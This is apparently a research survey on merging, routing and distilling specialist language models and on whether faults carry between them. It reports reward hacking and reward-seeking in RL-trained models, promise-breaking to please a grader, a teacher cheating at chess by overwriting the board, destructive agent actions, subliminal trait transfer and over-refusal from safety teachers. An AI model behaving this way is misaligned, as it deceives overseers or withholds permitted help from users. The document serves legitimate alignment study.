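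*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes merging 7-billion-parameter specialists in maths, code, tool use and safety. When the specialists had only fine-tuning and RL, the merged model averaged 36.9, up from 31.3 for the initial model. When their training also included another round of pretraining on large domain collections, the merged model scored 6.5 and barely functioned.

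### Merging first and distilling afterwards

*No Pain, More Gain* (September 2026) describes a method that starts MOPD from a merged model and adds more of a specialist's task vector when performance in that specialist's domain lags.

Three studies from November 2026 separate the contributions of merging and distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* used five specialists that handle images and text. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used six specialists from an industrial system, and *P2-MOPD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used four text specialists at each of two sizes. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each procedure closed. Within each row, both distillation runs had the same training budget.

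| Study | Merge alone | Distillation alone | Merge, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (30 billion parameters) | 74% | 66% | 92% |
| Liang and colleagues (35 billion) | 24% | 71% | 91% |
| Wang and colleagues (4 billion) | 43% | 47% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues (1.7 billion) | 32% | −16% | 81% |

Merging followed by distillation scored highest every time, but how much merging contributed varied widely. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, the merged model scored 67.6 before any distillation, about what the base model reached after 200 updates. Fifty updates then raised the merged model to 69.8, with the largest gains on benchmarks where a specialist still outscored it. Starting from the best single specialist worked almost as well, at 69.7, but that specialist had trained on several domains. With four narrow specialists, the merge finished 1.4 points ahead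 of the best one. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, merging raised the average from 24.92 to 31.48, and distillation added only another 0.74.

The specialists in Liang and colleagues' experiment were further from their starting model. Averaging the student with all six specialists kept only a seventh of each one's change. That was enough to recover most of the gain in business understanding, but performance on general reasoning and agentic tasks improved little, or got worse, until the parameters were close to the specialist's own. Here the merge helped mainly by bringing the student closer to its teachers before distillation began, raising behavioural overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the specialist.

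Their recipe also used a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher, to stop the student from drifting. Without it, recovery fell from 91.3% to 60.8%. After distillation, they merged in the one lagging specialist again and trained for ten more updates, which raised recovery to 97.0%. But the specialists beat the original student by only 3.6 points on average, so the 20 percentage points of recovery that merging added to distillation amount to about 0.7 points on the benchmarks.

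Wang and colleagues found a case in which distillation undid part of the merge. At 1.7 billion parameters, the merged model had recovered 44% of the medical specialist's gain, and distillation reduced this to 32%. A student trained on medical prompts alone did even worse, ending slightly below the base model, which suggests that interference from the other domains was not the cause.

Their remedy makes the merge weights trainable. Each weight matrix in the student's main layers becomes

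$$W=B+\sum_k\alpha_k\,\tau_k,$$

where training adjusts both the ordinary parameters $B$ and the numbers $\alpha_k$. The network can represent nothing new, but one small change in $\alpha_k$ moves a whole matrix toward a specialist. Average recovery rose to 95% at both sizes, and the average weight on the medical specialist rose from 0.25 to about 0.65. Random directions in place of the task vectors gave no such benefit. Within 100 steps, then, the medical teacher's probabilities did not lead the student to the teacher's skill, but its parameters did.

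Adjusting the weights before distillation seems to matter less. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* tried several adjustments, and the best finished 0.1 points above the equal-weight merge. None of these studies measured whether the specialists' faults survived, and merging, like MOPD, has no step to filter them out.

### What merging does to safety

A merge can dilute a fault that only one specialist has. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged adapters, small sets of added parameters that are trained while the base model stays frozen. Adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Merging one of these equally with a harmless adapter left at most 1% of this broad misalignment, while merging the medical and financial adapters with each other left 92% to 95%.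 Averaging had the same limit in the earlier one-step calculation.

The harmful behaviour that an adapter had learned directly was harder to remove than broad misalignment. In one merge with 40% of the weight on a harmless adapter, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who checked only for broad misalignment could miss the remaining harm. This may matter for reward hacking, which RL reinforces directly, although Zhou and Rodolà did not test it. They scaled the adapters to equal size in these tests. Without this scaling, one strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of harm with only 10% of the weight.

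Dilution can also weaken safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models back toward their base models, and the merged models' scores on a toxicity test fell to about the base level. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, but that test measures what a model knows, not whether it will share it. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, but merging does not guarantee this. The failed merge in Morrison and colleagues' experiment scored 9.1 on safety, below the initial model's 51.3, though it had lost almost every other ability too.

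Over-refusal can also persist after a merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model to grade how harmful a prompt is and another to refuse adversarial requests. They used four methods to merge the two with equal weights.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
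| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |

The merged models kept most of the refusal specialist's resistance to attacks and much of its over-refusal, but lost nearly all of the grading specialist's ability to grade harm. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not simply cancel. The refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer, so it may have been large enough to still work when halved, unlike the grading vector. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because grading still collapsed under three of the four methods when Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on as little data as the grading specialist. The grading score may also exaggerate the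 loss. The original model scored far below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades, which suggests that the test also penalises answers in the wrong format.

These results make it hard to rely on a merging method to select the right behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that TIES can preserve the dominant alignment signal and that DARE may reduce the spread of misaligned behaviour. But the dominant signal in the grading experiment was blunt refusal, and in Zhou and Rodolà's tests DARE preserved misalignment about as well as plain averaging, or better. Choudhary and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Hammoud and colleagues showing that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model less safe.

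Some abilities may require joint training. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity, and tested whether they could recover a word that the other model had learned to conceal. An adapter trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time, while no merge of two single-task adapters exceeded 12.6%. Recognising a harmful request inside a programming task might also require joint training, since it draws on both competence and safety, but this is speculation.

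### Keeping specialists apart as experts

In a standard language model, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward parts, the experts. For a token with internal representation $x$, their combined output is

$$y=\sum_{e\in\text{top-}k}p_e(x)\,F_e(x),$$

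where $F_e$ is expert $e$ and $p_e(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. Only the $k$ experts with the highest weights contribute.

In most mixture-of-experts models, the experts form during a single training run, and nobody assigns them subjects. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports that some studies found experts that handle particular languages or subjects, but that this result is not consistent. An expert's specialty need not match a human category such as "coding" or "safety".

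Another approach, which began in pretraining, trains models for chosen domains and then turns them into experts. Branch-Train-Merge (2022) trained copies of a language model on different domains and averaged their weights. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) kept the copies' feed-forward layers as separate experts, averaged the other layers, and then trained the combined model with a router. FlexOlmo (2025) kept the original model as an extra expert and froze the shared layers while the new experts trained. *MixtureKit* (2025) describes another successor, Branch-Train-Stitch, which leaves the specialists intact and links them to a central model in both directions.

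Morrison and colleagues extended this approach to fine-tuning and RL in April 2026, with a method called Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR). Each new expert trains beside a frozen copy of the initial model's feed-forward layers. When all the other layers were also frozen, as in FlexOlmo, a tool-use expert could not learn the special tokens it needed, and maths RL made almost no progress. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage of training, and all of them for RL. It then averages the shared layers across the specialists, puts the experts side by side, and trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

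The table shows BAR's scores as the experts were added one at a time.

| Model | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| With maths expert | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| With code expert added | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| With tool-use expert added | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| With safety expert added | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

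Adding the safety expert raised the safety score by 19 points with almost no loss in the other three skills. Safety had already improved before then, probably because every expert's training included general chat data. A maths expert fine-tuned only on maths examples scored 43.2 on safety, below the initial model, while one also trained on the general data scored 72.7. The safety score averages five benchmarks, so it does not show whether the final model refused more harmless requests.

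Across all seven categories, BAR averaged 49.1, compared with 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX and 36.9 for the better weight merge. Retraining one ordinary model on all the fine-tuning and RL data gave 47.8. Repeating the earlier pretraining stage as well gave 50.5, but a developer would have to retrain on every domain to update any one of them.

### Whether separate parameters contain a fault

BAR shows that specialists can share a network without losing much skill, but its experts are not isolated. The scores in the table come from a model that uses all five experts for every token. With only one active expert per token, its maths score fell to 12.2, lower than the initial model's. Each layer also passes the experts' combined output to the next layer, so a fault in one expert can affect the input to every expert in later layers.

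Reward hacking could also reach the combined model through the shared layers. BAR lets RL change these layers, and RL is the stage at which a specialist is likely to learn reward hacking. Some of the weight changes behind the behaviour could therefore be in attention layers that every token uses. Averaging those layers across four specialists would weaken the changes but might not remove the behaviour.

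Even a router that sent every prompt to the right specialist would not solve the problem. It would send a programming task with a flawed test to the code expert, the one most likely to have learned to exploit the flaw. Keeping the specialists separate might stop this hack from spreading to unrelated prompts, but it would not stop the code expert from using it on programming tasks. For the safety expert to correct the hack, the router would also have to give that expert influence over programming tasks, which could introduce over-refusal.

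Concentrating safety in a few experts would also make it fragile. Marbut and colleagues found that refusal is unevenly distributed across experts in three open mixture-of-experts models, and that single experts account for a substantial part of it. Later training that changed only a few experts might therefore weaken refusals.

Separate experts make repairs easier. When Morrison and colleagues replaced BAR's code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and the safety score fell only slightly, from 94.3 to 94.0. A developer who found the code expert hacking its reward could retrain only that expert, then average the shared layers again and retrain the router. It is uncertain whether this would remove the hack, because the expert replaced in the experiment was weak rather than faulty.

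## Whether a teacher's misalignment reaches the student

Merging can carry over a specialist's faults because it uses the specialist's parameters. In distillation the student receives only text or probabilities, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the teacher's faults often reach it even when the training prompts are harmless. In all of these experiments the teacher is fixed and doesn't learn from the student, so they are only indirect evidence about mutual distillation.

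### What reward training teaches besides the task

RL can teach a competence specialist to aim for whatever the grader rewards. This disposition, called reward-seeking, is more general than a few exploits. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, which makes them close to pure competence specialists. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies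 then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

As RL continued, the model's behavior depended more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. This dependence also increased on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. Reward hacking seems to strengthen the dependence. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

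Reward hacking can also spread between tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Whether hacking leads to broader misalignment is less certain. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack in the company's RL environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using four open models and programming problems whose tests had three exploitable flaws. Most of the models learned to hack, but the broader effects were inconsistent. When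 a 7-billion-parameter model learned about the hacks from invented documents, its overall misalignment score reached 12.8% in one run and 10.0% in another. Most of that came from one test about framing a colleague, on which it misbehaved 65% and 39% of the time, respectively. A 32-billion-parameter model scored about 6%, and in one setting the largest model's score fell.

A realistic competence specialist may optimize strongly for its grader's approval while showing only patchy misalignment elsewhere. Most of the distillation experiments use teachers that are much more misaligned.

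### How a trait crosses through unrelated data

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Students also picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning, even after filtering. The preference for owls transferred only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

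Their explanation rests on the shared starting point. They proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises the theorem. The Fisher approximation that Liu and colleagues applied to multi-teacher distillation gives the idea. Suppose teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training then moves it by a small amount $\delta$. The loss for imitating the teacher on some text $D$ is roughly

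$$\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta_0-\delta)^\top F_D\,(\theta-\theta_0-\delta),$$

where $F_D$ measures how strongly the model's outputs on that text respond to each change in its parameters. A first step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta F_D\delta$. The inner product of that move with the teacher's own change is

$$\eta\,\delta^\top F_D\,\delta\;\ge\;0,$$

because a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, which rules out negative curvature in $F_D$. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, unless the teacher's change has no effect on this text, in which case it stays put. The text need not mention owls. It only has to depend on some of the parameters that changed when the teacher acquired its preference. The argument covers a single small step, though, and it does not determine how much of a trait the student eventually shows.

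*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the transfer in terms of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. An instruction such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues reversed the student's shift along that vector, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. When steering had no effect for an animal, the preference for that animal did not transfer either. The account also suggests that transfer between models is difficult because two models can represent the same concept in different directions.

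A single steering vector does not seem to account for everything the student learns from its teacher. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, taught a model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's unrelated writing. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, and the teacher's explained 92%. A steering vector optimised for the task did as well as the student on ordinary inputs. But when the researchers shifted the inputs by half a unit, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

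In the same study, a teacher's tendency to cheat passed to its students. Dubiński and colleagues steered a 27-billion-parameter teacher until it cheated in nearly every game against a chess engine that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences, and students learned to match its next-token probabilities on them. Those students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone was not enough to cause the cheating.

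Students can also pick up conditional habits. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on numbers it generated answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Reward hacking is similarly conditional, because a specialist hacks only where it finds a flaw to exploit.

The student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. In 75% of the comparisons in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related one.

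### Whether the models must share weights

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found that shared initial weights help a trait pass from teacher to student but are not required. The study used small language models whose pretraining differed in controlled ways. Some pairs had the same initial weights but saw their training data in a different order, some shared the order but not the weights, and some shared neither. A preference for an animal passed from teacher to student in every condition, including between models of different sizes and architectures.

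The effect of shared weights on transfer depended on the training method. With number sequences, Tang and colleagues looked at the students that came to favour the animal more than any control student did. The median gain among these students was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both initial weights and data order. With on-policy distillation, pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

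The on-policy effect arose partly because the student could learn the preference directly from the teacher's probabilities. The students' text never mentioned the animal, but those probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including the animal's name. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply. It almost vanished between two models of different sizes.

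Copies of one base model share their initial weights, so this debate matters more for exchanges between model families, such as the Llama and Qwen pair in *DrugReason*. Tang and colleagues also found that swapping teacher and student could greatly change how much of a trait transferred, even between models of the same size and architecture. A 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. In any mutual distillation, a trait, harmful or not, might therefore transfer much more easily in one direction than the other.

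### Misaligned teachers and harmless prompts

The most thorough evidence on misalignment comes from Askin and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning on teacher text with off-policy and on-policy distillation. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on about 4,100 harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice or bad critiques of sports questions. The student was the original chat model, trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 topics, with up to five responses to each.

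For the two methods that use the teacher's text, an AI judge first discarded responses that looked misaligned or incoherent. The judge's threshold for discarding responses was stricter than the one used for evaluation. In evaluation, a response counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for being safe, truthful and helpful. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The original model's misalignment rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' was 83.3%.

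| How the student learned | Broad harmless prompts | Maths prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With the broad prompts, on-policy distillation moved the student's misalignment rate nearly four fifths of the way from the original model's to the teacher's. The student wrote all the text, and the teacher supplied only one probability per token.

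Off-policy distillation's small lead disappeared when results were averaged over all 12 kinds of teacher and all 12 kinds of test prompt. The two methods were about level on Llama, at 41.2% on-policy and 39.9% off-policy, and were also close on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-7B. Fine-tuning trailed both by roughly 10 to 13 points on all three models, probably because sampled text carries less information about the teacher than the teacher's probabilities do.

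Training on maths prompts passed on much less misalignment, even though the maths runs used about six times as many responses and twice as many training steps. A maths solution leaves little room for harmful advice, so misaligned and aligned teachers probably write similar solutions. In the approximation above, $\delta^\top F_D\,\delta$ would be small for such text. But the rate after maths training, 24.5%, is still more than three times the original rate, and competence specialists teach this kind of material.

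### Filtering the text while keeping the teacher

On-policy distillation might simply amplify the few harmful answers that a student happens to write. To test this, Askin and colleagues had the judge screen the student's responses before each update, which removed 15% to 20% of them. It made almost no difference:

| Model | On-policy, unfiltered | On-policy, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
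| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The harmful influence must therefore come through the teacher's scores for acceptable text. A filter that reads only the text cannot remove it.

Further tests separated the effect of the teacher from that of the text by having one model write the responses and another supply the probabilities. In one, the teacher was a Qwen3-14B model that had learned to misbehave as a medical tutor. Its student reached an average misalignment rate of 52.8% when trained on the teacher's own text and 51.7% when trained on text by a model that had learned to misbehave when summarising sports material. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates on the same two sets of text were 12.8% and 16.4%. The pattern of misalignment across test prompts also followed the teacher, regardless of which model had written the text.

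Students picked up some misalignment from a misaligned Llama teacher's probabilities even when the training text was correct solutions written for a maths data set. On 2,000 maths problems, students reached 21.8% with those solutions and 28.0% with the teacher's own. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kinds of misbehaviour pass to the student, while the data determine how much.

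The kind of request mattered more than its subject. On Llama, students of teachers that had learned to misbehave as tutors reached 59.2% with on-policy distillation, while students of misaligned summarisers reached 17.7%. On Qwen, grouping the teachers by subject instead gave rates between 37.6% and 41.0%. If hacking follows the same pattern, a fault learned on agentic coding might spread more readily to other agentic work than to ordinary conversation about code, though the experiment did not include agents.

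There is evidence that misalignment can pass between agents through fine-tuning on text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on a destructive agent's records with the unsafe actions removed. When students could investigate before acting, their rate of destructive behaviour was 20.0 points higher than that of a control group trained on records in the same format. The control was necessary because, in a simpler test with a single action, random records alone raised the rate by 15.2 points by teaching the student to act at once.

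### Restoring alignment

Askin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with a misaligned student and using the original, aligned model as its teacher. All three training methods brought misalignment back to about the original level. For Llama, the average fell from 75.3% to 0.4% on the broad prompts, and for Qwen from 70.1% to 0.6%. (Part of the evaluation set differed from the one behind Llama's 6.7%, so those figures are not directly comparable.)

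The aligned teacher reduced the student's misalignment even when the training text was harmful. The student trained on 800 of the same prompts and harmful answers that had misaligned it, but this time it was trained to match the aligned teacher's probabilities at each token. Its misalignment fell to 3.3% on Llama and 0.4% on Qwen.

Aligned teachers restored alignment almost fully, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference, since a recently misaligned student might easily return to its earlier aligned behavior.

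The experimental design probably contributed too. The aligned teacher was the model the student had started from, so it only had to undo a small, recent change. The researchers also removed the worst examples from the misaligned teachers' text but didn't filter the aligned teacher's. In on-policy distillation, a misaligned student writes harmful answers that an aligned teacher can score as unlikely, while an aligned student rarely writes anything that gives a misaligned teacher such a clear chance to push it the other way.

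### When the teacher only gives a grade

In some mutual training, models grade or comment on each other's answers instead of imitating them. A grade contains much less information than a full set of probabilities, but it can still carry a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, a judge gave each list one score, and the students learned from the scores through GRPO. Each judge was a copy of the student's base model that preferred a particular animal, and its score was the likelihood it assigned to the list. Kim and Choi compared students whose judges differed only in their favourite animal.

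In 17 of the 46 valid settings, the student's preference moved reliably toward its judge's animal. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the names students gave in their answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi tested the cause directly in two settings by replacing each score with the average of the two judges' scores. Transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before, so in these settings it depended on the differences between the judges' scores. In two settings, the order of the scores was enough to produce transfer, without their exact values.

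Kim and Choi also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. These dispositions produced a reliable shift at some point in seven of 12 settings and affected the students' answers in four. The shift was sometimes away from the judge's preference, so the effect is hard to predict. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge belonged to another model family or was a larger model. These results suggest that exchanging grades between two specialists from one base model would reduce the spread of faults but not reliably prevent it. Doing so would also lose most of the information that makes distillation efficient.

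### Two teachers that pull in opposite directions

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) come closest to setting a competence specialist against a safety specialist. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people to achieve its goal and one less willing. They tested all three models on a benchmark in which an AI manager must either pursue an operational goal or avoid a stated risk of human harm. The original model avoided harm 50.6% of the time, the harm-accepting version 24.9%, and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%.

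Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Separate students, whose base models differed from the teachers', learned from each version's correct answers. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a Granite student, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers based on a Mistral model. It also did not reliably carry over to whether students refused harmful requests, so a student can become more willing to accept harm and still pass a refusal test.

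The signal was concentrated at about 2% of positions, where the word one teacher had written was not the word the other would have chosen. Leaving those positions out of the loss, rather than the same number of random positions, reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 26.1 to 9.5 points. For Qwen the gap fell from 27.1 to 19.6, and neither student's accuracy changed significantly. Developers of two specialists could find such positions easily because they have both models. Two models with high behavioural overlap could still differ at such positions, because the overlap measure ignores the order of the likely tokens.

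In on-policy distillation the gap was smaller:

| Teacher that scored the student | Qwen2.5-7B avoids harm | Granite-4.1-8B avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-accepting version | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Harm-avoiding version | 35.8% | 42.5% |

In Tang and Yen's study, the harm-accepting teacher moved students further than the safe teacher did, which seems to contradict Askin and colleagues' result. But the harm-accepting teacher was much further from the original model, by 25.7 points compared with 5.7, so students had more change to pick up. Relative to each teacher's own change, the harmful influence was stronger on Qwen and the safe influence was stronger on Granite. Later safety training, which rewarded preferred answers, left students of the harm-accepting teacher less harm-avoiding than students of the original model, so recovery is not always as complete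 as it was in Askin and colleagues' study.

### What this implies when both policies learn

If realigning is easier than misaligning, mutual distillation might remove most of the competence specialist's misalignment while passing little of it to the safety specialist. Some evidence supports this even for methods like CoPD, in which each specialist teaches only on its own prompts. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on aligned answers of almost any one kind reduced misalignment in many other kinds of answer. A safety specialist that teaches only on safety prompts might therefore correct some of its peer's behaviour on other prompts.

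A two-way exchange differs from two one-way runs because neither teacher stays fixed. Suppose one policy misbehaves 75% of the time and the other 7%, and each round of imitation moves both rates a little toward each other. If both rates move at the same speed, they meet at 41%. If the misaligned policy moves four times as fast, it covers four fifths of the 68-point gap, and they meet at about 21%. The safer policy then misbehaves three times as often as when it started, even though the exchange strongly favoured alignment. Real misalignment rates may not combine this simply, and the ratio of the two speeds can't be determined from Askin and colleagues' results. They trained until misalignment levelled off, so their main figures measure where students ended up more than how fast they moved.

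Their experiment also did not reward the student for its harmful answers during realignment. A competence specialist that hacks its reward would keep receiving that reward, which could restore the hack after each round of imitation and give it another chance to spread to the peer. A safety reward could counteract this, but only on prompts where it applies and only if it detects the hack. This also makes realignment alongside a compromised task teacher harder than realignment by an aligned teacher alone.

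Askin and colleagues' teachers gave bad answers 83.3% of the time, far more often than the RL-trained hackers in Golechha and colleagues' study misbehaved outside their training tasks. A milder teacher would probably pass on less misalignment. But fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers may leave a shallower habit than long RL does, and in o3 the tendency to follow the grader kept growing as RL continued. That tendency might be harder for an aligned peer to remove. It might also be harder to detect, because a reward-seeking model will behave honestly when it predicts that the grader rewards honesty.

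## What a safety teacher passes on

An aligned teacher can undo a student's recent misalignment, but a safety specialist may also pass on excessive caution or weak general ability. Several 2026 studies measured these side effects in one-way distillation. Most of them used a copy of the student with safety instructions in its prompt as a stand-in for a safety specialist trained with RL.

### Safety learned in pretraining

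The clearest benefit appears in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, which tests whether a student can acquire the more durable safety that its teacher learned during pretraining. Safety learned only after pretraining often erodes when developers fine-tune a model on something harmless. To train the teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, its developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safer text and turned the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the teacher's counterpart with ordinary pretraining.

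The student learned by on-policy distillation on prompts from SafeLM's safety data, with reverse KL over its 16 most likely tokens at each position. This made up 70% of the loss, and the other 30% was ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data, which preserves general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after. They measured general ability as average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

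| Model | Attacks succeed, before | Attacks succeed, after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42 |
| Student, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00 |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12 |
| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51 |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20 |

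Before the maths training, all the students looked safe. Afterwards, only the student that had learned on-policy from SafeLM was much safer than the baseline. The off-policy version also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the source of the training text may not explain the whole difference.

The student also avoided most of the teacher's weakness in general knowledge. SafeLM scored 26.56% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing would give 25%, while the student scored 48.43%. The instruction data helped. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama student without it lowered the general ability score from 51.10 to 47.35 and made the student's safety less durable, perhaps because the data included safety examples.

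A teacher can probably still pass on a weakness to its student. In another experiment, a teacher that had never seen hazardous biology in pretraining taught the student, Zephyr-7B, to give fewer correct answers on that subject. The student then scored 17.89 on GSM8K, while a copy of Zephyr that had unlearned the same material by another method scored 32.45. The teacher scored 10.61.

The safety advantage was smaller for larger students from another model family. After the maths training, attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama succeeded 11.86% of the time with SafeLM as teacher and 16.66% without it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. A competence specialist that returned to RL after imitating a safety teacher might therefore keep its safety if the RL were clean, but lose it if the RL rewarded hacks.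 The study did not test RL. It also did not test the students on harmless requests that look harmful, so some of the safety gain could be excess caution.

### A teacher that becomes too cautious

*Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read both text and images. The teacher was a copy of the student with a constitution, a set of written safety principles, in its prompt. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the principles.

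The principles made the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more like refusals, and the student's answers changed in the same way. On BeaverTails-V, judges compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means no change. A 4-billion-parameter student's safety score rose to 64.52%, but its helpfulness score fell to 25.00%. Reverse KL worsened the drop in helpfulness by penalising any answer outside the teacher's narrow range. When Wen and colleagues added forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain, helpfulness recovered to 45.86%, but safety fell back to 50.76%.

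On VLGuard, another safety benchmark, the student's score for complying with safe requests rose slightly, from 94.98% to 96.59%. Much of the lost helpfulness must therefore have come from less detailed answers rather than blanket refusals.

Wen and colleagues explain the loss geometrically. A constitution tells the model what to avoid but gives it no target answer. Let $s$ measure how unsafe a response is, and let $\rho$ describe how the direction of unsafety relates to the direction of expressiveness, meaning length and variety. They derive a change in expressiveness of roughly

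$$v\approx\frac{\rho\,c}{1-\rho^2}\,\max(0,\,s-s_{\text{limit}}),$$

where $c$ is the strength of the safety pressure. If $\rho$ is negative, pushing a response back inside the limit also makes it less expressive. This fits their results, but the sign of $\rho$ is an assumption of the model.

To fix this, the researchers calibrate the teacher before distillation. They fine-tune it on two kinds of examples, both with the principles in the prompt. The first kind pairs ordinary requests with the original model's answers. The second pairs safety-related requests with answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites those answers in its own style, and the researchers sample them to match its usual length.

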